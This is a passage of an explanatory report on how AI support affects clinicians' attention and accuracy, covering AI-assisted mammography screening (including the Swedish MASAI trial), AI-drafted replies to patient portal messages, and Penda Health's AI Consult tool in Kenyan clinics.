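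*Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time in breast tomosynthesis* (van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2021) removed this choice by having 18 radiologists read the same 240 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart and in random order. Tomosynthesis combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image, which takes longer to read than an ordinary mammogram. With AI, the average reading time fell from 41 to 36 seconds per scan. It fell most, by about 30%, on scans with the lowest risk scores. On one healthy woman's scan, the average fell from 36 seconds to 19.

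The radiologists also found more of the cancers with AI (79.2%, compared with 74.6% without it), so reading faster didn't make them less accurate overall. But the effect on reading speed varied widely, from 42% faster for one radiologist to 38% slower for another. The maker of the AI also took part in this study.

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. AI saved an average of 18.0 seconds on scans without cancer and 11.1 on scans with it. The consultants, the most experienced readers, saved 15.8 seconds on scans without cancer but only 4.9 on scans with it. Everyone used the AI in the second round, so some of the saving may have come from practice.

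Not every study fits this pattern. In *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*, a Chinese study, AI saved more time on cancers (from 221 to 101 seconds) than on normal scans (from 202 to 112). Shin and colleagues also cite a study of chest X-rays at health checks in which radiologists took longer over normal images with AI. Still, the better-controlled comparisons suggest that radiologists give somewhat less attention to scans the AI rates as low risk, usually spending only seconds less on each.

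### Where radiologists look

Radiologists may save those seconds by hesitating less or by searching less of the image. Eye-tracking can help distinguish the two. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, recorded the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, their overall accuracy improved and their total reading time didn't change significantly, but they looked closely at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the area around a cancer.

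Jessie Gommers, a lead author of the study, said in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores had probably reassured radiologists and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases. High scores prompted a more careful second look.

This shift in attention helps when the AI marks the right place. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The typical reader caught 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it.

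The readers' eye movements changed much less than their results. On the cancers the AI had missed, they paused to look at a point 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. As with the medical students' drug lookups, tracking only where the readers looked would have greatly understated how much worse they did.

The AI also wrongly marked 14 scans without cancer. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with AI and 21% without it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows one such scan. Six of the ten readers marked it for recall without AI, but only two did with it. The AI gave its marks scores of 35 or less out of 100, which readers may have taken as a sign that the scan was probably fine.

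Taib and colleagues' experiment was a small pilot, and nearly a quarter of its scans contained a cancer that the AI had missed. The readers also had little experience with AI. With more, they might have learned to distrust software that failed this often, or to trust more reliable software even more. The study is good evidence that experienced readers can miss cancers they would otherwise have caught, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real screening. RSNA (2023) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment, where wrong AI advice sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience.

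AI marks can also make people search more. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found that three radiologists spent 4.9 seconds longer on chest X-rays and looked at more of the lungs when a box correctly marked the problem. The radiologists always saw the boxes in the first round, so practice may have made them faster in the second.

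### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a policy of reducing the time radiologists spend on scans with lower AI scores. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. One radiologist read each scan that scored below 10, and two read each scan that scored 10.

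Radiologists could see the score while they read. For scans that scored 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn on these marks only after finishing their own reading. They were also told to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%, unless the AI was obviously wrong.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening, or within two years.

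| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

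Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the women had slightly fewer interval cancers, though that difference could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial met its target of ruling out a rise of 20% or more. An 18% rise would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

The higher sensitivity is encouraging but easy to misread. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused trouble, but both kinds raise the sensitivity figure. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which makes it less likely that most of the extra cancers were harmless. Results from later screening rounds should make this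 clearer.

### Why fewer readings did no measurable harm

The programme removed the second reading only from scans below the top risk score, where it was least likely to matter. The riskiest tenth kept their second reading, and every scan still had a human reader. The Swedish researchers set this rule in advance and counted the results, whereas a nurse who skips a visit to a monitored patient on a busy night has to judge the risk alone and in a hurry.

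The AI also found cancers that radiologists might have missed. The trial tested the removal of a second reader together with the AI's scores and marks, so its results can't be used to separate the harm of the first from the benefit of the second. Radiologists may have missed some cancers without the second reader but found more with the AI's help. A programme that removed the second reader without giving the remaining one the AI's help couldn't count on the same result.

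The trial's results also reflect any informal reduction in attention. Radiologists who read a scan alone knew its score, and some may have read low-scoring scans faster. Hernström and colleagues counted readings but didn't time them, so we don't know how much faster. But the interval cancers include any that these radiologists missed and that came to light within two years.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that Denmark's programme cut its reading workload by 33.5% with AI, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans. Many Swedish regions have also begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

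### If the AI becomes less accurate

MASAI used one version of one AI system, with one make of mammography machine. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had read screening scans for more than five years. The trial doesn't show what would happen if a software update or a new machine made the AI less accurate, or if radiologists who had always worked with AI replaced those who had learned without it.

Hall (2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, who warns that even experienced colleagues may overlook such a change once they are used to an AI that performs well. Pesapane makes a similar point in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too* and advises radiologists to notice when they are reading faster.

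The experiment by Taib and colleagues suggests why this could be serious. Suppose the AI misses a cancer and gives the scan a low score. If two radiologists working without AI each had a 71% chance of catching it, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would catch it 92% of the time. A single radiologist with AI would catch it 39% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because two radiologists tend to miss the same difficult cancers and the experiment was artificial. But if the AI started missing more cancers, a programme that used one reader for most scans would have less protection than a programme that used two.

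A screening programme might also take years to notice a less accurate AI. Doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group. If a less accurate AI raised this number by 20%, there would be about 16 more, an increase that random variation alone could produce. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local scans. This should reveal a problem much sooner than waiting for interval cancers, and a set with many known cancers would need far fewer scans than a random audit.

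### How much time AI could free

Gommers told The ASCO Post that radiologists could use the saved time for other clinical work, which might shorten patients' waiting times (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*). MASAI didn't measure this. Hovda and colleagues estimated how much time Norway would gain if AI replaced one of the two readers for every scan, which would save slightly more readings than the Swedish approach.

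The estimate covers all 16 Norwegian breast centres, where 95 radiologists filled about 71 full-time equivalent posts in 2024. At one minute per reading, they spent 6.5 person-years reading screening scans, or about 9% of their working time. Halving this would free 3.3 person-years, or 4.5% of their time. Spread evenly, that is about six working days a year for each radiologist.

Even this saving may be an overestimate. Hovda and colleagues assumed that each reading took a minute, to allow for work the system doesn't record, but the recorded average was 41 seconds and the median 25. They also left out the time needed to install, test and maintain the AI.

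Reading normal scans faster would free even less time. If AI tagged 57% of Norway's scans as normal, as it did in Germany, and both radiologists read each of those scans ten seconds faster, Norway would save about 0.6 person-years.

A small rise in recalls could use up the time AI saves, because assessing a recalled woman takes a radiologist about an hour. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 person-years, more than AI would save. By the same arithmetic, a rate of about 4.9% would cancel the savings. The much smaller difference in recalls in MASAI would use up only about a tenth of the time saved in Norway.

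Reading screening scans takes up little of radiologists' time because they also assess recalled women and examine patients who have symptoms. Hovda and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of AI in screening may be helping to find more cancers.

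## AI-drafted replies to patients

Primary care doctors spend a larger share of their day on messages than radiologists spend reading screening scans. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* puts the typical load in the United States at about 150 inbox messages and 1.5 hours a day, some of it after the clinic has closed. That is an average of 36 seconds per message.

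Many of these messages come through a patient portal, a secure website or app where patients can ask questions, request repeat prescriptions and follow up on test results. Nearly 90% of US health systems have one (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*). Patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020 (Olsen, 2026, *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*). Office visits rose too, so the messages don't seem to have replaced them.

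Many health systems now use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. At the Dutch hospital studied in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), the software sends the model the patient's message, some instructions, and details from the record such as age, allergies, drugs and future appointments. The doctor sees the message and the draft together, starts from either the draft or a blank reply, and has to review the text before sending it. The doctor is usually the only person who can catch an error in the draft before the patient reads it.

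### Doctors and planted errors

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how often doctors notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, and edited the drafts until they were ready to send. Four of the 18 drafts contained a serious error.

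Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. In the fourth case, a child had typical signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, but the draft contained only general information about stomach viruses.

In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The condition often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so it can look like a stomach bug, but it can kill a child who doesn't get hospital treatment quickly. A doctor who recognised it would have needed to delete the draft's reassuring advice and tell the family to take the child to an emergency department at once. Correcting the wording or adding a line about drinking fluids would have left the child in the same danger. Only five of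 the 20 doctors flagged the problem.

Between 13 and 15 doctors missed each of the four errors, according to a summary on the medical reference site epocrates, and the average doctor missed two-thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 95% of the doctors found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said the drafts reduced mental effort and 75% considered them safe to use.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per error must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as checked would have wrongly included these drafts.

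The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show how many errors the drafts caused. A doctor writing from scratch wouldn't have copied the misspelled drug name, but might have given the same outdated vaccine advice from memory. In the prescribing experiments, students missed about half of the harmful orders even without software, so some doctors would probably have missed the child's illness too.

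The study was also a small simulation with doctors from a single hospital system. No real patients were involved, which may have made the doctors less careful than usual. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, and if errors are rarer in real drafts, doctors may check them less than they did in the study.

### Reading more and writing less

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured the time drafts take in real use. Between March and June 2024, 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at the University Medical Center Groningen answered 919 messages, with drafts written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The figures in the table are medians, so the stages don't add up to the totals.

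| How the clinician replied | Replies | Time before starting the reply | Time writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank reply | 390 | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| From the draft, with at least a 10% word match | 227 | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| From the draft, with less than a 10% match | 302 | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

Clinicians who used a substantial part of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing but took 19 seconds longer to start, probably because they were reading the draft. The total times, 157 and 153 seconds, did not differ significantly.

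If anything, this comparison favours the drafts, because clinicians chose when to use them and presumably did so when the draft looked good. The 153-second figure also excludes the 302 replies in which clinicians started from the draft and then replaced nearly all of it, although they may have opened some of those drafts by accident. On the other hand, replies that used the draft were longer (a median of 54 words, compared with 34), so patients may have received fuller answers for the same amount of work. The hospital had also told the model not to give medical advice, which limited how useful its drafts could be.

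Other hospitals have had similar results. In one American trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. In another, times didn't change, but clinicians reported less mental load and exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, also found inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

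Clinicians at a New York health system replied about 20 seconds, or 7%, faster per message with AI drafts, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which reports the same research, found that the 75 clinicians used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never received a reply, which gave clinicians more to look through. A newer study, reported by Overton (2026) in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, found no drop in after-hours work.

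### How much a doctor would have to change

In July 2026, Dartmouth researchers presented an analysis based on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing replies themselves. It gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require a change of diet, while the physician asked in reply whether she could be pregnant.

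*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to a few hundred messages, but did not observe anyone editing. Clinicians had written all the replies in the study's 146,000 conversations themselves, between 2020 and 2024, and the hospital did not use AI drafts for live messages. Before the comparison, the researchers used most of the conversations to train models.

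The researchers estimated how much editing a draft would save by counting the sentences it shared with the doctor's own reply. Roughly, the score is twice the number of matching sentences divided by the total number of sentences in both replies. Suppose a doctor would have written four sentences, the draft has eight, and two match. The doctor would have to delete six sentences and add two, and the score would be 4/12, or 33%.

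The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, scored 26% on 100 partly synthetic messages. On 300 real messages, for which the researchers used only small models on their own server, average scores ranged from 9% to 14%. These scores are low, but when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 24%. A low score can therefore mean that two good replies differ, and a doctor might willingly send a draft that scored badly. The score also treats deleting a sentence as equal to writing one, and leaves out the time spent reading and checking the draft.

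The Dartmouth study shows what kind of problem a doctor has to look for when editing a draft, though it doesn't show that editing takes longer than writing. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the small models did so in only 2% of drafts unless the researchers adapted them. The models proposed treatment in 82% of drafts, compared with 19% of clinicians' replies. A missing question, such as the one about pregnancy, is harder to spot than a wrong statement because the draft can read well without it. Instructions that described what good replies contain raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 26%, so this weakness is at least partly fixable.

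Drafts from newer models may also need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafts from two hospital-run models as better than those from Epic, a large supplier of health records software, and expected them to need less editing. The study covered only 51 messages, and some of the drafts' clinical recommendations still caused concern.

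### Where the saved time comes from

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) had nine eye doctors in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, different doctors wrote an answer from scratch, edited a draft from OpenAI's GPT-4o, or told the model what to change. Writing an answer from scratch took an average of 52.0 seconds, while editing a draft took 27.9.

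Nearly all of this saving came from drafts the doctors didn't change. They edited 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took an average of 50.2 seconds, about as long as writing from scratch. The averages imply that the 110 unedited drafts took about 21 seconds each. That is long enough to read the question and a draft of about 55 words, but it leaves little time to consider what might be missing.

Some doctors knowingly left in advice they disagreed with. One draft told patients to wait a week after surgery before washing their hair, and a doctor who would have said two weeks let it stand because it was "not completely wrong". Another said the drafts could change how doctors think. (In Kenya, some clinics avoid this by having the clinician write first and the AI comment afterwards.)

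Yet the answers were better with drafts. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, and seven of the edited drafts. Answers written from scratch were much shorter, and one doctor recalled worrying while writing them, "Am I forgetting something?" For common questions about a single operation, the model's drafts were mostly accurate and more complete than a busy doctor's answer would be. Sharma and colleagues didn't plant errors in the drafts, and the questions didn't depend on a patient's record. A standard answer is much less suitable for a message about a vomiting child.

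Doctors who read each draft carefully, compare it with the record and rewrite what they would have put differently may save no time, as in Groningen. Large time savings may come from doctors sending drafts they barely checked, as many in Biro's simulation seem to have done. A hospital that introduces drafts to relieve its doctors will see those savings as a success unless it also looks for errors.

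The dilemma can be avoided, because a draft can save typing without reducing thought. In Groningen, clinicians who started from a blank reply spent a median of 88 seconds writing. If a draft needed no changes and took an extra 19 seconds to read, a clinician could save about 70 seconds and still spend as long as before on the patient's message and record. But doctors do some of their thinking while they write. A doctor given a draft reply to the vomiting child's family can agree that it sounds reasonable without deciding what is wrong with the child, a decision they would have to make if they wrote the reply themselves.

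### Telling a real saving from lost checking

Hospitals already record how long doctors spend on each reply and how much of the draft they change, but neither figure measures how well they checked it. A doctor may reply quickly after properly checking a good draft, or leave a draft unedited because it is correct. Doctors may also edit a draft and still miss a dangerous error. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) criticises measures of how much text changed as superficial. Its automated error checker found relatively more subtle reasoning errors in replies when clinicians had used drafts, including failures to recognise that a patient needed more urgent care.

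A better test would measure both time and errors. A hospital could provide drafts for a random selection of messages, so that the same doctors answered some messages with drafts and some without. Reviewers would check all the replies against the patients' records and count serious errors, without knowing which replies had started as drafts. If drafts saved time without adding errors, the saving would be real, but if errors increased, some of the saving would probably have come from doctors checking less.

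If one draft in 100 contained a serious error, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 drafts to find 100 serious errors. At two minutes per draft, this would take more than 300 hours.

The hospital could get an answer sooner by occasionally adding an invented patient's message to doctors' real inboxes, with their agreement but without telling them which message was invented. Some doctors would see it with a faulty draft, some with a good one and some with none. If 80% recognised the sick child without a draft but only 40% did with the faulty one, the hospital would know that the draft was stopping some doctors from using their own judgement. Doctors would be answering among their usual messages and interruptions, and no real patient would receive a wrong reply. This test would measure how often doctors catch an error, while the review of ordinary replies would show how often such errors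 occur and whether drafts prevent others.

Results should be separated by type of message because the risks differ so much. In *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, Cheng (2026) reports that edits involving clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but scheduling edits took the most time overall because they were so common. If drafts handled appointments well, doctors could save time on those messages with little danger, and keep writing their own replies when a patient described new symptoms.

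## Kenyan clinics where AI reviews the clinician's notes

At Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians write their notes and a language model then checks them for problems. Doctors who receive an AI draft, by contrast, see the model's answer before they have written their own.

Penda's clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day. They rely on clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship and see patients of all ages on their own. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to turn to. She describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but an alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high.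 She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart problem.

The alert came from a tool called AI Consult. It directed Njeri's attention to a sign she would otherwise have passed over, but it saved her no work. Unlike a ward sensor or a night camera, it doesn't replace any of the carer's own checks. The danger is that clinicians will check their own decisions less because they expect the software to do it.

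### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks a clinician's notes as they are written. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five important fields of the electronic record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and drugs) and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A signal comes back in under three seconds on average. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the notes unchanged.

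Penda's first version, from February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of visits over eight months, with the share rising from 4% to 47%. The researchers warned that overconfident clinicians don't ask for help. For example, a clinician who is sure that a baby has a cold has no reason to click. Penda therefore began running the tool in the background of every visit in January 2025.

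Penda first tried running the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In another early version, the screen showed nothing when the model found no problems. Clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, so Penda added the green tick to let them move on.

### The case for letting the clinician go first

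A clinician who has already written a diagnosis can compare the model's advice with it. Wrong advice then has to change a decision the clinician has made, rather than supply one they haven't. If the model overlooks a problem, the clinician has already had a chance to find it. The safety net in German breast screening also comes after the clinician's own assessment.

A mid-2025 trial in Pakistan tested how doctors perform when AI advice is available from the start. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations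 for three of the cases.

These doctors averaged 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who had sound advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is an average over all six cases, so if the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three. The doctors scored lower even though they had taken the course and were free to ignore ChatGPT. But every doctor had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. It also didn't test whether the doctors would have done better by writing their own diagnosis first.

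Writing notes before the model reviews them may protect clinicians less than it seems to. Clinicians know that the model will read every note, so they may write the first version less carefully and wait to see what it flags. The model also responds after each step, so a green tick on the patient's history appears before the clinician has written a diagnosis and may suggest that there is nothing more to ask.

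Having the clinician write first can also weaken the model's advice, because the model reads what the clinician thinks. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models in 21 configurations. When the researchers added a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The rate fell most for GPT-4o, by 29.8 points, and barely changed for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

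A clinical officer who has overlooked a disease could therefore get a second opinion that omits it too. AI Consult partly avoids this because the model first reads the patient's history before the clinician enters a diagnosis. A newer model would probably reduce the problem further.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The model checked the other clinicians' notes in "shadow mode", which recorded its signals without displaying them. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors graded the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results leave out February, when clinicians were getting used to the tool.

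| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The error rates in the table come from the paper's figures for how many visits it took to prevent one error. The rates are high in both groups, and about half of the visits with AI still had a treatment error. Two doctors who graded the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error, which makes the rates uncertain but shouldn't favour either group. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the graders and took part in the analysis.

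At first, clinicians hardly responded to the red signals. In both groups, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red signal unresolved, although only one group could see the signals. Penda then began a campaign. Colleagues coached each other, managers told clinicians how their rates compared with their peers', and Penda publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

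Errors followed a similar pattern. In February, before the campaign, clinicians with AI made 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors, but both differences could have been due to chance. The later improvement therefore reflects the software and the campaign together, so a clinic that installed only the software might gain much less.

### Learning or dependence

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first response in any category was red also fell over time, from 45% to 35%. In the other group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned from the warnings. If they had begun to leave the checking to the model, their first attempts should have become worse and set off more red signals. The same trend appeared in history-taking alone, so it doesn't just reflect early warnings that improved later decisions.

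Some of this may be clinicians learning what to write down. For example, missing vital signs could set off a red signal, so a clinician who had always measured them would get fewer signals by recording them more often. Clinicians with AI wrote longer notes than those without it throughout the study.

Learning and dependence can also occur together. A clinician may stop making the mistakes the model flags most often, yet come to rely on it for rarer ones. Ten weeks is a short time for skills to fade. Penda could test for dependence by switching the tool off for clinicians who had used it for a year, then comparing their decisions with those of clinicians who had never had it.

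### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a second study, which began four days after the first ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

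Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI (102 patients) and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not (94). The two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the difference was not statistically significant. Plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

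Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits. When clinicians had AI, the odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been rating the model's text. The trial found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics, or in how many adults began treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

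The two studies found different effects on visit length. In the first, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without it, and the extra time came mostly in visits with many signals. At that slower pace, a clinician with a full waiting room would see about a fifth fewer patients an hour. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians may have become quicker with practice, or the two studies may have measured visits differently. Neither study found that AI saved time, so it freed no attention for the patients still waiting.

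### Telling good advice from bad

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians in these cases gave good advice too little weight more often than they trusted bad advice.

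In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of the 2024 version, doctors reviewed 1,469 records and found harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians' final notes included 67 of these recommendations, even though clinicians left 62% of all notes unchanged after reading the model's advice. Penda's own early audit of 100 cases had found no unsafe advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, as in the later review, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 3,000. Either the reviewers applied different standards or the tool's advice had changed.

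Clinicians in Nigeria had similar trouble. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied community health workers at two clinics who wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after feedback from a language model. The workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions. Of all the suggestions, 53% would have brought the plan closer to that of a doctor who examined the same patient. Of those the workers followed, 58% did, so they chose only slightly better than at random. Writing a plan first let them compare it with the advice but did not give them the knowledge to judge which was right.

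### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

The simplest explanation for the trial's result is that most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A child with a cold who gets an unnecessary antibiotic has received poor care but will probably be well in two weeks.

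Suppose AI prevents a treatment error in 7% of visits, as in the 2025 study, and one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within 14 days. AI would then prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients, or about seven in the trial's AI group. Chance could easily hide a difference that small. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and one of them told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Some benefits, such as better blood pressure control, would also take much longer than two weeks to appear.

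Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients apparently wanted a drug and looked elsewhere for one when the clinician rightly refused. Counting return visits or visits elsewhere as an outcome could therefore make better prescribing look worse.

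The improvement in care may also be smaller than the improvement in notes. In the Nigerian study, doctors who had examined the patients compared the plans written before and after the model's feedback, without knowing which was which, and saw little or no improvement. Academic doctors who reviewed the records of 59 selected patients, but never met them, found an error rate about 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. For the same patients, the examining doctors found a difference of less than four points, which could have been due to chance. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right. They could also read the test results and the examining doctor's notes. Both Penda studies also judged clinicians' decisions from the records, and no second doctor examined the patients to find what the clinician had failed to ask or write down.

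### When the tick is green and the decision is wrong

Korom and colleagues also reported how often the graders found an error after each final signal.

| Final signal | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

A green tick meant a lower risk of error for everything except tests, where the signal made no difference. But one in five diagnoses with a green tick still contained an error, as did one in three treatment plans. Penda had deliberately made the tool less sensitive to some problems, such as gaps in the history, because clinicians ignore software that warns them too often. So a tick doesn't mean that an independent doctor would find nothing wrong, though a clinician with five more patients waiting may take it that way.

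Neither study measured whether seeing the tick made clinicians miss more of these errors. Total errors fell in the 2025 study, so any such harm was smaller than the benefit of the warnings. In visits with few signals of any colour, treatment errors were about equally common with and without AI, which is mildly reassuring. But GPT-4.1 graded those visits, and it may miss the same problems as GPT-4o because both are OpenAI models.

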